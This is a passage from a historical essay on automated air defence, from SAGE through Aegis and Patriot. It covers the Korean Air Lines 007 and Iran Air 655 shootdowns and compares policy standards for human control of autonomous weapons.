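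Equipment seems to have been the immediate cause. The Air Force had developed the F-15 and F-16 to fight overseas, far from any SAGE center, and Tactical Air Command, which flew them, took over the home interceptors in 1979. Cost was the underlying cause. In 1961 NORAD had wanted to buy directional antennas, for about $23 million, to protect the SAGE data link from jamming. The Defense Department stopped the purchase because it had decided not to improve SAGE any further, and NORAD warned that it could no longer be sure of controlling its weapons under heavy jamming.

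Few people minded the loss of automatic steering because controllers didn't need it for their peacetime job. A controller could easily guide two fighters by voice to a single Soviet bomber, so that the pilots could look at it and fly alongside. Air Force Magazine describes such escorts as a typical Cold War scene. Automatic steering had been useful because it let a controller handle more aircraft in a mass raid, and by the 1980s few planners were preparing for one.

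Odle saw both arrangements within a few years. Apparently between his two periods at Duluth, he served in Alaska, where controllers had no computer to calculate interceptions and no data link, so they did everything by voice. He dealt with real Soviet aircraft in Alaska but only ever practised at Duluth, which had one of the most automated air defence systems in the world. The Air Force had evidently put its automation where it expected the largest attack on American cities, rather than where encounters were most frequent.

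### The Soviet counterpart

American accounts of Soviet air defence from people around SAGE are unreliable. In the 1998 lecture, Earnest said that Air Force intelligence had reported a Soviet system like SAGE but that "somehow it never materialized". Edwards had found only one source, from which he got the impression that Soviet air defence was extremely decentralised and that everyone shot at whatever they saw.

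The Soviet Union built a comparable system, called Vozdukh-1, and used it from the 1960s. Ground computers worked out an interception and sent commands over a data link to the fighter's Lazur receiver. The pilot's instruments showed him the heading, height and speed to fly. In later interceptors such as the MiG-25P, the autopilot could follow the commands directly. Near the target, the pilot switched on his radar, found the aircraft, locked on and fired.

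On paper this left a Soviet pilot with about the same tasks as an F-106 pilot in close control. The greater difference was probably that Soviet commanders expected officers on the ground to direct the interception, and a pilot had less freedom to choose his own attack the way Latta had over North Dakota. Soviet designers also kept developing the data link after the Americans had largely given up steering by it. The MiG-31, which entered service in the early 1980s, could receive targets from the ground and exchange them with other MiG-31s. This added automation made the crews more independent of the ground, because a group that lost contact could continue by itself.

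### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that the autopilot of the Boeing 747, which was flying from Anchorage to Seoul, had been holding a fixed compass heading instead of following the planned route, and that the crew had not noticed. The airliner drifted hundreds of miles off course and crossed the Kamchatka peninsula, near which an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying earlier that night.

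Soviet officers had more than two hours between the first radar contact and the attack. They made each decision themselves and passed their orders by voice. Transcripts that Russia released in the 1990s show a senior general saying the aircraft might be civilian. The commander of the fighter base on Sakhalin dismissed this because the aircraft had flown over Kamchatka and had not identified itself. The Su-15 pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported that the aircraft's lights were on. He fired warning bursts from his cannon, but without tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew may never have seen them. He then received the order to destroy the target and fired two missiles.

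In a 1996 interview, Osipovich said he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft. He had not told ground controllers, because nobody had asked him. He also thought a civilian type could be doing military work. The investigators found that the Soviet commanders had assumed the intruder was an RC-135 and had not made every effort to identify it.

A person was in the loop at every step, and the pilot was close enough to check the target by eye. Since 1951, American planners had relied on this visual check when flight plans failed to identify an aircraft. It failed here because the officers had already settled on an explanation, the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace, and the pilot, the only person who could see it, treated identification as someone else's job. Removing computers from the process would not have helped, but a system that required the pilot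 to report the type of aircraft before anyone could authorise an attack might have.

### A trend that reversed in one place

American pilots steered by a controller's voice in 1950, by a ground computer's commands in 1965, and mostly by voice again in 1985. Tracking stayed automatic, and onboard computers still timed the release of weapons. SAGE's way of gathering and displaying information also spread well beyond air defence. Volmar traces most of nearly two dozen later Air Force command systems back to it.

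Choosing targets and ordering launches never became automatic in SAGE. When someone in the 1998 audience asked whether it could launch a weapon without human intervention, Earnest said no, because one officer always had to designate the target and a second had to launch against it. Edwards added that the designers had considered doing without the officers.

The return to voice control is good evidence against the idea that a military never hands an automated task back to people. It is weaker evidence that people will keep control when it matters, because the Air Force dropped the faster method when it stopped paying for a defence against mass bomber raids, not because it believed pilots and controllers should do the steering. The Navy and the Army still expected to face many fast attackers at once, and in the same years engineers were building Aegis and Patriot for them, systems that could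 also fire by themselves.

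## Systems that can select and fire by themselves: Safeguard, Aegis and Patriot, 1975–2003

In SAGE, an officer had to designate an aircraft before any weapon went after it. The missile defences that the US Army and Navy built from the 1970s onwards made that step optional. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that a person activates after choosing its target, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target itself after a person activates it. By this definition, SAGE was semi-autonomous even when its computers were steering fighters, while Safeguard, Aegis and Patriot could also operate autonomously.

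### Safeguard: release first, then stop if necessary

The Army built Safeguard to shoot down ballistic missiles with nuclear-armed missiles, the long-range Spartan and the short-range Sprint. It was in service only in 1975 and 1976 and never faced an attack. Its missiles were near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and its command center was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, next to NORAD's.

A warhead from an intercontinental missile falls at around four miles a second, so one that is 400 miles away arrives in less than two minutes. No controller could have assigned and steered interceptors by hand in that time, least of all against many warheads. *Data Processing System*, a chapter in Bell Laboratories' history of Safeguard, describes a computer that handled almost the whole engagement. It identified and tracked incoming objects, allocated missiles to them, calculated where to intercept them,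 and issued the orders that launched and guided the missiles. According to the chapter, people had three jobs: releasing the nuclear weapons, monitoring the automatic operation, and taking manual control "if required".

Safeguard's weapons first had to be released. After the President gave permission, officers at the air defence commander's operations center entered the release on special equipment that sent a coded message to the system. They could also withdraw it. A separate code, sent from Safeguard's own command center, turned a switch in each missile's launch cell. In the safe position, this switch broke the circuits that charged and triggered the missile's firing unit and blocked one of the launch signals. The computer could therefore track a warhead and plan its interception, but it could not launch a missile until people had moved the switches.

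The switches did the same job as Bomarc's dummy plug with the red streamer, but officers in another state could operate them within seconds. Earlier Army safety systems had relied on the responsible officers being close to the weapon. Safeguard also had to release its weapons faster than any system the nuclear safety committee had reviewed.

Once the weapons were released, officers could intervene from their consoles. *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, another chapter of the same history, lists the controls by name, and the names mostly explain themselves:

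| Control | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|
| Hostile Identification Enable | Allow the system to treat objects as hostile |
| Missile Allocation Control | Influence how the system divides its missiles among targets |
| Hold Fire | Prevent launches, at all targets or at one |
| Cease Engage | Stop an engagement that has begun |
| Force Intercept | Order an attack on a particular target |
| Nuclear Enable Inhibit | Block the use of the nuclear warheads |

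The commander could apply Hold Fire, Cease Engage and Force Intercept to individual targets, and the tactical director could control the launch and detonation of individual missiles. In principle, these controls gave officers as much power over each target as a SAGE controller had. But if a Safeguard officer did nothing, the computer carried on with the attack, whereas a SAGE controller had to squeeze the trigger of his light gun or the bomber was left alone. People were in the loop for the decision to use nuclear weapons at all, but for each interception they were on the loop, able to intervene without having to approve it.

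They may not have been able to do much with this power. To use Hold Fire on one object, an officer had to find it on his screen, doubt the computer's judgement and act, all within a fraction of those two minutes. The designers do not seem to have counted on this, since the computers at the radar sites had a spare for every type of unit but the one in the command center had none. *Ballistic Missile Defense Center* explains that this computer did not control radars or missiles in flight, so its failure would not greatly weaken the defence. The commander's consoles were evidently not essential to fighting the battle, though officers at the missile site had consoles of their own.

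### How direct the line from SAGE to Aegis was

The Navy began developing its own computer network, the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), in 1956, two years before the first SAGE direction center opened. Work calls it a smaller version of SAGE, built to control the air defence of a group of ships. Aegis entered service on cruisers in the 1980s and added control of the ship's own missiles.

According to the Navy's inquiry into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, the large screens on an Aegis cruiser showed aircraft and ships in symbols inherited from NTDS. Aegis ships also shared their tracks over a data link, much as SAGE centers had passed tracks to one another.

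The connection between SAGE and NTDS is looser. Both kept tracks in a computer, displayed them to officers at consoles and helped the officers choose a weapon, but Work's description of NTDS does not show that the Navy copied SAGE's programs or machines. The Navy also had its own reason to automate. Work dates the first push to the mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, before the atomic threat to American cities that led to SAGE. Ships facing dozens of attackers would probably have needed something like NTDS even if SAGE had never existed. SAGE seems to have influenced Patriot, an Army system for defending areas on land, even less, beyond the general idea of a computer that keeps tracks and proposes engagements.

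### What the automatic mode changes

With both Aegis and Patriot, a person can order each launch, but both also have an automatic mode for raids too large for their operators to handle. In Work's classification they are "human-supervised" autonomous weapons, meaning that an operator can override them and quickly return them to manual control.

The operator's role in Patriot depends on the system's mode. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, quotes one account in which only the final launch decision needs a person, and another in which the system can apply lethal force with minimal human oversight. These can both be right, because the second fits automatic mode and the first does not. The radar, tracks and missiles are the same in either mode, but in automatic the operator is on the loop rather than in it, so an attack goes ahead if he does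 nothing, as with Safeguard.

Operators have to switch the automatic mode on deliberately, and it works only within limits that people have set. On the day the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, for example, one of its two close-range guns was in automatic anti-aircraft mode, but with "hold fire" on. The ship's computer also followed preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. One rule automatically marked an unidentified track as "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, which no airliner in the Gulf could have done.

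How long an operator has to object depends mainly on the target:

- time to decide = (range at detection − range at which the ship must fire) ÷ closing speed

The time an Aegis or Patriot crew has to decide whether to fire depends on how far away the target is detected and how fast it approaches. Flight 655 appeared on radar 47 miles from *Vincennes*, and the captain wanted to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles. It covered those 37 miles at an average of about 5.3 miles a minute, which gave the ship seven minutes. A low-flying missile detected at 20 miles and travelling at 600 knots would be 10 miles away after one minute. A ballistic missile descending at two miles a second would cover 37 miles in less than 19 seconds.

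Short-range systems leave people the least time to intervene. Bode and Watts report that several take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it, and that the Russian Tor-M1 can take as little as eight. In six seconds, a person can press a stop button only if he has already decided that something is wrong.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Airbus A300 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. A person made every important decision. The ship's tapes recorded the data its computer held at each moment and which buttons many of the operators pressed, so Fogarty (1988) could compare the computer's data with the crew's understanding almost second by second in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*.

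The crew had reasons to expect an attack. American warships were protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War, and in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Afterwards the Navy told its captains they did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. That morning *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, and it entered Iranian waters during the fight, according to a less heavily censored copy of Fogarty's report.

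Flight 655 took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, and the ship detected it at once. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes later the identification supervisor reported a radio code associated with Iranian F-14s, and another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen. The crew told their superior in Bahrain that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, provided they warned the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard.

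Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. In the last half-minute before he decided, he heard reports that it was descending towards him. He turned the firing key, another officer confirmed the order aloud, and a third person pressed the button that authorised firing. The ship launched its missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away, and they hit it at 8 miles, a distance it would have covered in about 20 seconds at its recorded speed.

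The crew's picture of the aircraft differed from the computer's on almost every point that mattered:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or believed by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Radio identification | Code 6760, in a mode that civil aircraft use | A military code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude at firing | About 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
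| Route | Within a 20-mile-wide airway | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that this was "still a matter for human judgment". But the data that would have helped the crew judge was correct and available on their consoles.

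### How an airliner became a fighter

The military code probably came from another aircraft. *Vincennes* had two ways of reading identification codes. The main computer attached each code to a track, and for Flight 655 it held only the civil one. The identification supervisor also had a separate indicator that read codes from whatever area its "range gate" covered. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate had to be moved by hand and stayed over the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there may have answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried radio signals much further than normal that day.

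He therefore accepted a machine's reading without checking which aircraft it came from. This was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, though on a small scale, since the indicator worked as designed. The large screen then made the mistake seem more authoritative, because it could show a typed label such as "F-14" next to a track but couldn't show altitude as it changed. The officers in charge could see the wrong identification there, but would have had to look at a smaller display for the evidence against it.

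The reports of descent are harder to explain. Fogarty suggests that the man making them either read out distances that others took for altitudes or confused the two himself. This is plausible because the distance in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers. As the airliner flew in from 12 miles to 10, it climbed from about 12,000 feet to 13,000, but anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet would have thought it was descending. Several people later remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell.

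Bode and Watts favour another explanation. The ship had first given the airliner the track number 4474, which Aegis automatically changed to 4131, and 4474 then went to an American aircraft. Fogarty ruled out that two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but his timeline shows that someone called up 4474 about two minutes before the launch. That person would have seen an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the supposed F-14 at 445 knots, some 60 knots faster than the airliner was flying. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and one brief look cannot account for everything the crew believed, but any system that reassigns track numbers without warning can mislead its operators.

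The chain of command made the errors harder to catch. Rogers had moved his most trusted air defence officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post responsible for checking the reports. A more junior operator stepped in, calling out updates whenever the internal voice circuit was free and eventually shouting them. The trusted officer passed the reports on without looking at the readout in front of him. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable.

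Navy doctors who examined the case thought the stressed operators had unconsciously fitted what they saw to what they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". Recent experience would have strengthened the expectation. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Silence after a challenge therefore looked hostile. But the airliner's crew were busy with their climb and probably weren't listening to the civil emergency frequency. *Vincennes* sent some of its warnings on a military frequency, addressed to an "Iranian fighter", and none of the warnings that Fogarty quotes gave the airliner's radio code. The frigate USS *Sides* gave the code in a challenge on the civil frequency, but only shortly before the launch.

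The false information spread beyond the ship. In his first public account, Crowe said the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared this account with Fogarty's findings.

*Sides*, about 18 miles away, had no Aegis system but tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Two of his crew identified it as a civil flight, and people in the control room grew excited and shouted about a commercial aircraft. *Sides* had an easier decision because the ship wasn't fighting gunboats and the airliner was going to pass it rather than fly straight at it, but its crew still reached a better conclusion with less advanced equipment.

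### Whether more automation would have saved the airliner

Work attributes the disaster to the "cognitive overload" of commanders facing too many threats at once, and writes that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. Much of the inquiry supports him. Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats, with one of his guns jammed and the ship turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

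Rogers tried to gain time by waiting while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 10. This gave him roughly a minute and a half more, but the false reports that the aircraft was descending reached him during that period. The extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the altitude readout.

Some of Fogarty's proposed remedies were small pieces of automation. He wanted the indicator's range gate to follow the selected track automatically, which would probably have prevented the F-14 report, and an option to display altitude on the large screen. Crowe added that captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also recommended research on stress, and training in which some practice targets flew like airliners. According to Bode and Watts, the Navy then did seven years of research that led to changes in Aegis's displays.

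His superiors disagreed about how much difference better information would have made. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter. He thought the crew would have assumed the aircraft was hostile even without the F-14 label, because it had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer. If Crowe was right, a perfect display might not have saved Flight 655, because it could not have shown the pilot's intentions and the crew would still have had to decide how much risk to accept from an aircraft they could not identify.

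Crowe may have underestimated how strong the correct data were as evidence when combined. If an aircraft leaves an airport that has a flight scheduled that morning and climbs steadily along an airway, at an airliner's speed and with a civil code, it is much more likely to be an airliner than any one of those facts suggests. People under fire are bad at combining such evidence, and software could have done it for them. Work's argument is therefore a strong case for decision-support systems that point out when the data contradict the label given to an aircraft.

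The shooting down of Flight 655 is a much weaker case for letting the machine fire. The preset identification rule for high, fast aircraft would not have marked the airliner as an enemy, but the crew had already done so. An automatic mode that took its identifications from the crew would have acted on their mistake, without the minute and a half that Rogers spent hesitating.

### Patriot and the opposite error

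During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in airspace that Patriot was supposed to protect. Work relies on the ability to return such a system to human control as a safeguard, and he notes that it matters most when friendly aircraft are flying in the area the system defends. That was the situation in both shootdowns, and the safeguard failed each time.

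John Hawley, a Patriot specialist whom Bode and Watts quote, helps to explain why supervision is so difficult. In his account, intercepting a ballistic missile is too complicated and too fast for a person to take part directly, so the computer has to carry out most of the interception. The operator can then become a "warm body" who watches a control station, yet he is still responsible for noticing the rare occasion when the machine is wrong. To do that, he has to continuously track and interpret information from many sources, although he has little else to do that would hold his attention.

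If such a system classifies 99 out of 100 tracks correctly, an operator who accepts every classification will also be right 99 times out of 100, and he will be faster than a colleague who checks. He learns from experience that checking wastes time. A wrong classification looks like the correct ones before it, and he may have only seconds to notice it. Because trusting the machine is usually sensible, even diligent and intelligent operators can develop automation bias in this setting.

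The reliability of an alarm also depends on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky. If a battery tracks 1,000 friendly flights and wrongly classifies one in 500 as a missile, it produces two false alarms. If it also correctly identifies one enemy missile in the same period, two of its three alarms are false, even though the system is right 99.8 per cent of the time. An operator who knows only that the system is highly accurate will trust each alarm too much. Bode and Watts therefore want operators to understand a system's known weaknesses, including its trouble with classifying tracks, and to be able to question its choice of target.

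The crew of *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite mistake. The machine's data was right apart from the one stray code, but they believed one another instead. Bode and Watts mention that analysts sometimes call this "under-trust", though they themselves put more weight on how badly people and machines work together under pressure. Correcting both kinds of error at once is difficult, because an instruction to believe the display would have helped on *Vincennes* but would do harm in a battery whose display shows a friendly aircraft as a missile. Crews need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and they can learn that only by seeing it fail in training, often enough that they keep looking for failures.

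Such training still does not give operators more time to decide. Rogers had almost four minutes and could have asked two other ships for their information. A Patriot operator facing what appears to be a ballistic missile has far less time, and if the missile is real, each second he spends checking brings it closer to the people he is there to protect.

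## Rules on human control and air defence as a precedent, 2012–2026

Aegis and Patriot had been in service for more than 25 years before the Pentagon issued a general policy on how much control people should keep over such weapons. Work recalls that by 2009 the technology had advanced far enough that weapon designers were asking the defense secretary's office what the limits were. The office answered in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Campaigners, scholars and the Red Cross have since proposed stricter standards, and governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014. People on different sides cite air defence as a precedent because it is where militaries have automated parts of an engagement for longest.

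### What each standard reserves for people

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify which levels are appropriate. According to Work, it does not require a person to be in or on the loop throughout an engagement, though some readers think it does. The Directive sets up a procedure through which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy, and they may approve a weapon that nobody supervises once it is switched on.

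Under the Directive, how much review a weapon gets depends mainly on whether an operator or the weapon itself chooses the targets. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose single targets or "specific target groups", while a machine may find, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the weapon. A weapon that chooses its own targets normally needs senior approval before development and again before it enters service. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand are exempt from this review, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets.

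The Pentagon revised the Directive in January 2023 but kept its basic structure and the phrase about appropriate judgment. The definitions are still disputed. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July 2026 that they need an update, so they were presumably still in force then.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It later listed the requirements for such control: predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, a timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result. This standard depends more on how well a person decides than on when in the engagement they do so. In a 2014 paper, the group described a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person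 does not control the attacks, even though they approve each one.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher, proposed a graded version in *What Makes Human Control over Weapons Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019). They used a scale of five levels that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had drawn up:

1. A person examines the situation, chooses the target and starts the attack.
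2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program chooses a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program chooses a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program chooses a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the highest levels of control the default and let states agree on exceptions, such as allowing defences against incoming missiles to operate at level 4. They want people in the process to catch malfunctions, to bear legal responsibility, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death.

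The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon much as Work does, but stresses how little the user knows. Once the weapon is active, anything that matches a general "target profile", such as a radar signature, can trigger an attack, so the user may not know exactly what it will hit. In May 2021 the ICRC called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For the rest, it wanted limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians, as well as supervision by someone who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

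The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a legal reason for those limits. It argues that every attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because only people can judge whether an attack is lawful and they cannot do so after activation. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area, while it is active. Nobody can do that for a large area over a long period.

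| Standard | What people must do | What a machine may do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Choose the target or group of targets, or activate a weapon that the rules allow to choose its own | Detect, track, identify, rank, steer and time the shot |
| Article 36 | Decide to attack with enough information and time, and be able to intervene | Any step that leaves this decision informed and timely |
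| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Choose each target, unless states have agreed on an exception | Suggest targets; in exceptional cases, attack unless someone vetoes it |
| ICRC | Judge in advance every attack that could follow, then supervise | Choose among military objects, such as missiles, within a limited area and time |

### Three cases from the SAGE years

An F-106 whose autopilot was following SAGE's commands does well under all four standards. The weapons controller chose the bomber with his light gun, and the pilot locked on, armed the weapon and consented to its release. The Directive allows a machine to time the shot, as the F-106's computer usually did. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the interception was at level 1, or level 2 if the controller picked the bomber from options on his screen. When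 people say SAGE removed the operator, they usually mean that it took over the steering, and none of these standards requires a person to steer.

Article 36's test is harder to apply. At night, the pilot knew only the target's radar echo and what the controller told him, and he might have less than a minute to lock on and take over. A pilot who always squeezed the trigger when told to would have resembled the person with the fire button. But he could also question the controller, fly alongside the aircraft to look at it, or refuse. How much control pilots had depended on how often they did those things, and we can't learn that from a description of the equipment.

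A Bomarc in flight is a less clear case. An officer chose its target and could sometimes switch it to another aircraft before it dived. In the dive, the missile's own radar found the target and homed on it. The Directive treats such homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the selected targets will be in front of the radar when it switches on. The ICRC similarly leaves out weapons that lock on to a "pre-defined" target. Whether a Bomarc counts as autonomous therefore depends on whether its radar could reliably find the aircraft the officer had chosen. The evidence that it could was a single successful test in June 1960.

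The two definitions also differ on weapons sent at a group of targets. Work describes the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds an armoured vehicle for itself. The Pentagon calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the group of vehicles. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, such as skeets, as autonomous weapons. Bombers in tight formation could appear to SAGE as one track. If an officer had sent a Bomarc at such a track, the missile's radar would have picked the bomber. The launch would have been semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but arguably autonomous under the ICRC's.

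In a paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for autonomous weapons. A Bomarc missile met the first two while cruising, though SAGE could reject a change of target. On the available evidence, it met none of them during its dive, so nobody could catch a malfunction at that stage. Catching malfunctions is the first of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three purposes of human control.

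A White House framework of 2024 forbids federal agencies to use AI in ways that remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. Such a rule might not have covered the launch of a nuclear-armed Bomarc, because Eisenhower had authorised nuclear air defence in advance and the launch might have involved no new presidential decision.

The third case is a Nike battery that fires at a bomber assigned to it by the ATABE program. People had already decided that the bomber was hostile, and the program selected the battery to attack it. This was level 3 if an officer approved each assignment, and closer to level 4 if assignments went straight to the batteries, provided that a battery commander had time to refuse. The Directive would probably permit either arrangement, since it lets machines rank targets that people have selected.

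The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, would exclude ATABE even more clearly. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, whereas the Pentagon and ICRC definitions mention only selecting and engaging. Read literally, the UN wording excludes any system in which people identify the target, even if the machine does everything else. An air defence system that fired automatically at whatever its crew had labelled hostile would fall outside the definition, even though crews can mislabel targets, as the crew of *Vincennes* did.

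In a large raid, ATABE also determined which bombers got through, and therefore who was left undefended. None of the standards covers this effect, since they concern only who comes under attack.

### DiNapoli's case against the loop

DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop classifying weapons by whether a person is in or on the loop, and should adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. He points out that Pentagon policy never uses the term "the loop", though officials use it constantly. He is a US Army lawyer, so the argument comes from inside the institution that has avoided the term "meaningful human control".

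They also use it as if it were binding. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". This is compatible with Work's reading of the Directive, because rules of engagement can be stricter than general policy. But commanders can change rules of engagement quickly, so a safeguard that exists only in those rules is easier to lose.

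DiNapoli's first objection is that a person's position depends on how one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is defined as driving the car, but on the loop if it is defined as only controlling the speed. The same ambiguity applies to an F-106 pilot, and dividing an engagement into steps mostly resolves it.

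It does not solve his second problem, that being "in the loop" sets no minimum standard for what the person does. He cites C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but the window before the gun fires is so short that some analysts consider the operator out of the loop. The term covers an officer who approves a launch after two seconds, without time to think, as well as one who has two minutes to consider it.

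The third objection is that the loop draws attention to the last person who touched the system and away from its designers. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, who had lost track of which console was steering the ship. Safety investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made such mistakes more likely. The SAGE programming error that sent fighters wide of their turns was a milder case, since the controller at the console was not at fault.

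By contrast, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the commander of NORAD, which had relied on SAGE, argued for more automation. He told a Senate committee in February 2020 that some of NORAD's systems still had a human in the loop, and that in some "the human is the loop". He wanted to move to a human *on* the loop, so that machines could do what they did best and people could concentrate on the decisions they had to make for ethical reasons. Everett and his colleagues had divided the work in SAGE in much the same way in 1957. However, a human on the loop could also mean a system that attacks unless someone stops it, and SAGE never worked that way.

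"Meaningful" is arguably as vague as "appropriate". DiNapoli believes the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in practice, though in a disjointed form. If so, the new label might change little. Work worries that it could change too much. Some advocates think control is meaningful only if a person can stop the weapon at every step. For the CBU-105, that would require 40 operators, each watching one skeet for a few seconds. The term is useful because it makes evaluators ask what the operator knew and how long he had. They could ask the same under the Directive, but the word "appropriate" doesn't prompt them to.

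### Work's eight decades

Work presents air defence as part of a long and mostly reassuring record. He counts eight decades of American weapons with some autonomy, starting with Fido, a torpedo that homed on the sound of German submarines from May 1943. He then turns to SAGE, which later sent updates to "shooters" without human intervention. He concludes that such weapons have been effective, reliable and safe, and that once a person has deliberately decided to attack, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone.

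He points out that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from their aiming point, while modern guided weapons usually land within tens of feet. According to an analysis he cites, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentified targets, and people made most of those mistakes. He argues that if commanders had to supervise every step, they might go back to cruder weapons that need no supervision and kill more bystanders.

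The evidence on accuracy is strong, but it only shows that a precise weapon hits what someone aimed it at. The missiles that *Vincennes* fired hit their target. The figures from Afghanistan show that people often misidentify targets, but they don't show that a machine would have made fewer mistakes with the same information.

SAGE is weak support for a claim about safety in combat, because it was never in combat. Its record consists of exercises against friendly aircraft, in which a mistake cost a simulated bomber. The same difficulty affects most of the truly autonomous weapons on Work's list:

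| Weapon | What it did | Record in war |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR, 1979 | Sea-floor mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo | Intended for a war with the Soviet Union, which never came |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, early 1980s | Flew to a ship's estimated position and searched the area | Never used |
| LOCAAS, after 1991 | Searched for missile launchers on land | Never entered service |
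| Aegis and Patriot, 1980s | Could select and fire at aircraft and missiles under supervision | Used in war, with fatal errors |

The long record of successful use that Work describes is mainly of semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles and the CBU-105, for which a person had chosen the target or group of targets. This record supports letting a weapon finish an attack that someone has specified, but it provides much less evidence about weapons that choose targets themselves, for which the combat evidence comes largely from air defence.

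Work's best example of restraint is LOCAAS, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and then drove off to hide. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Its tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never put LOCAAS into service because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for a longer time.

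A rough calculation shows why the area matters. Suppose there are five civilian trucks per square mile and the weapon mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher:

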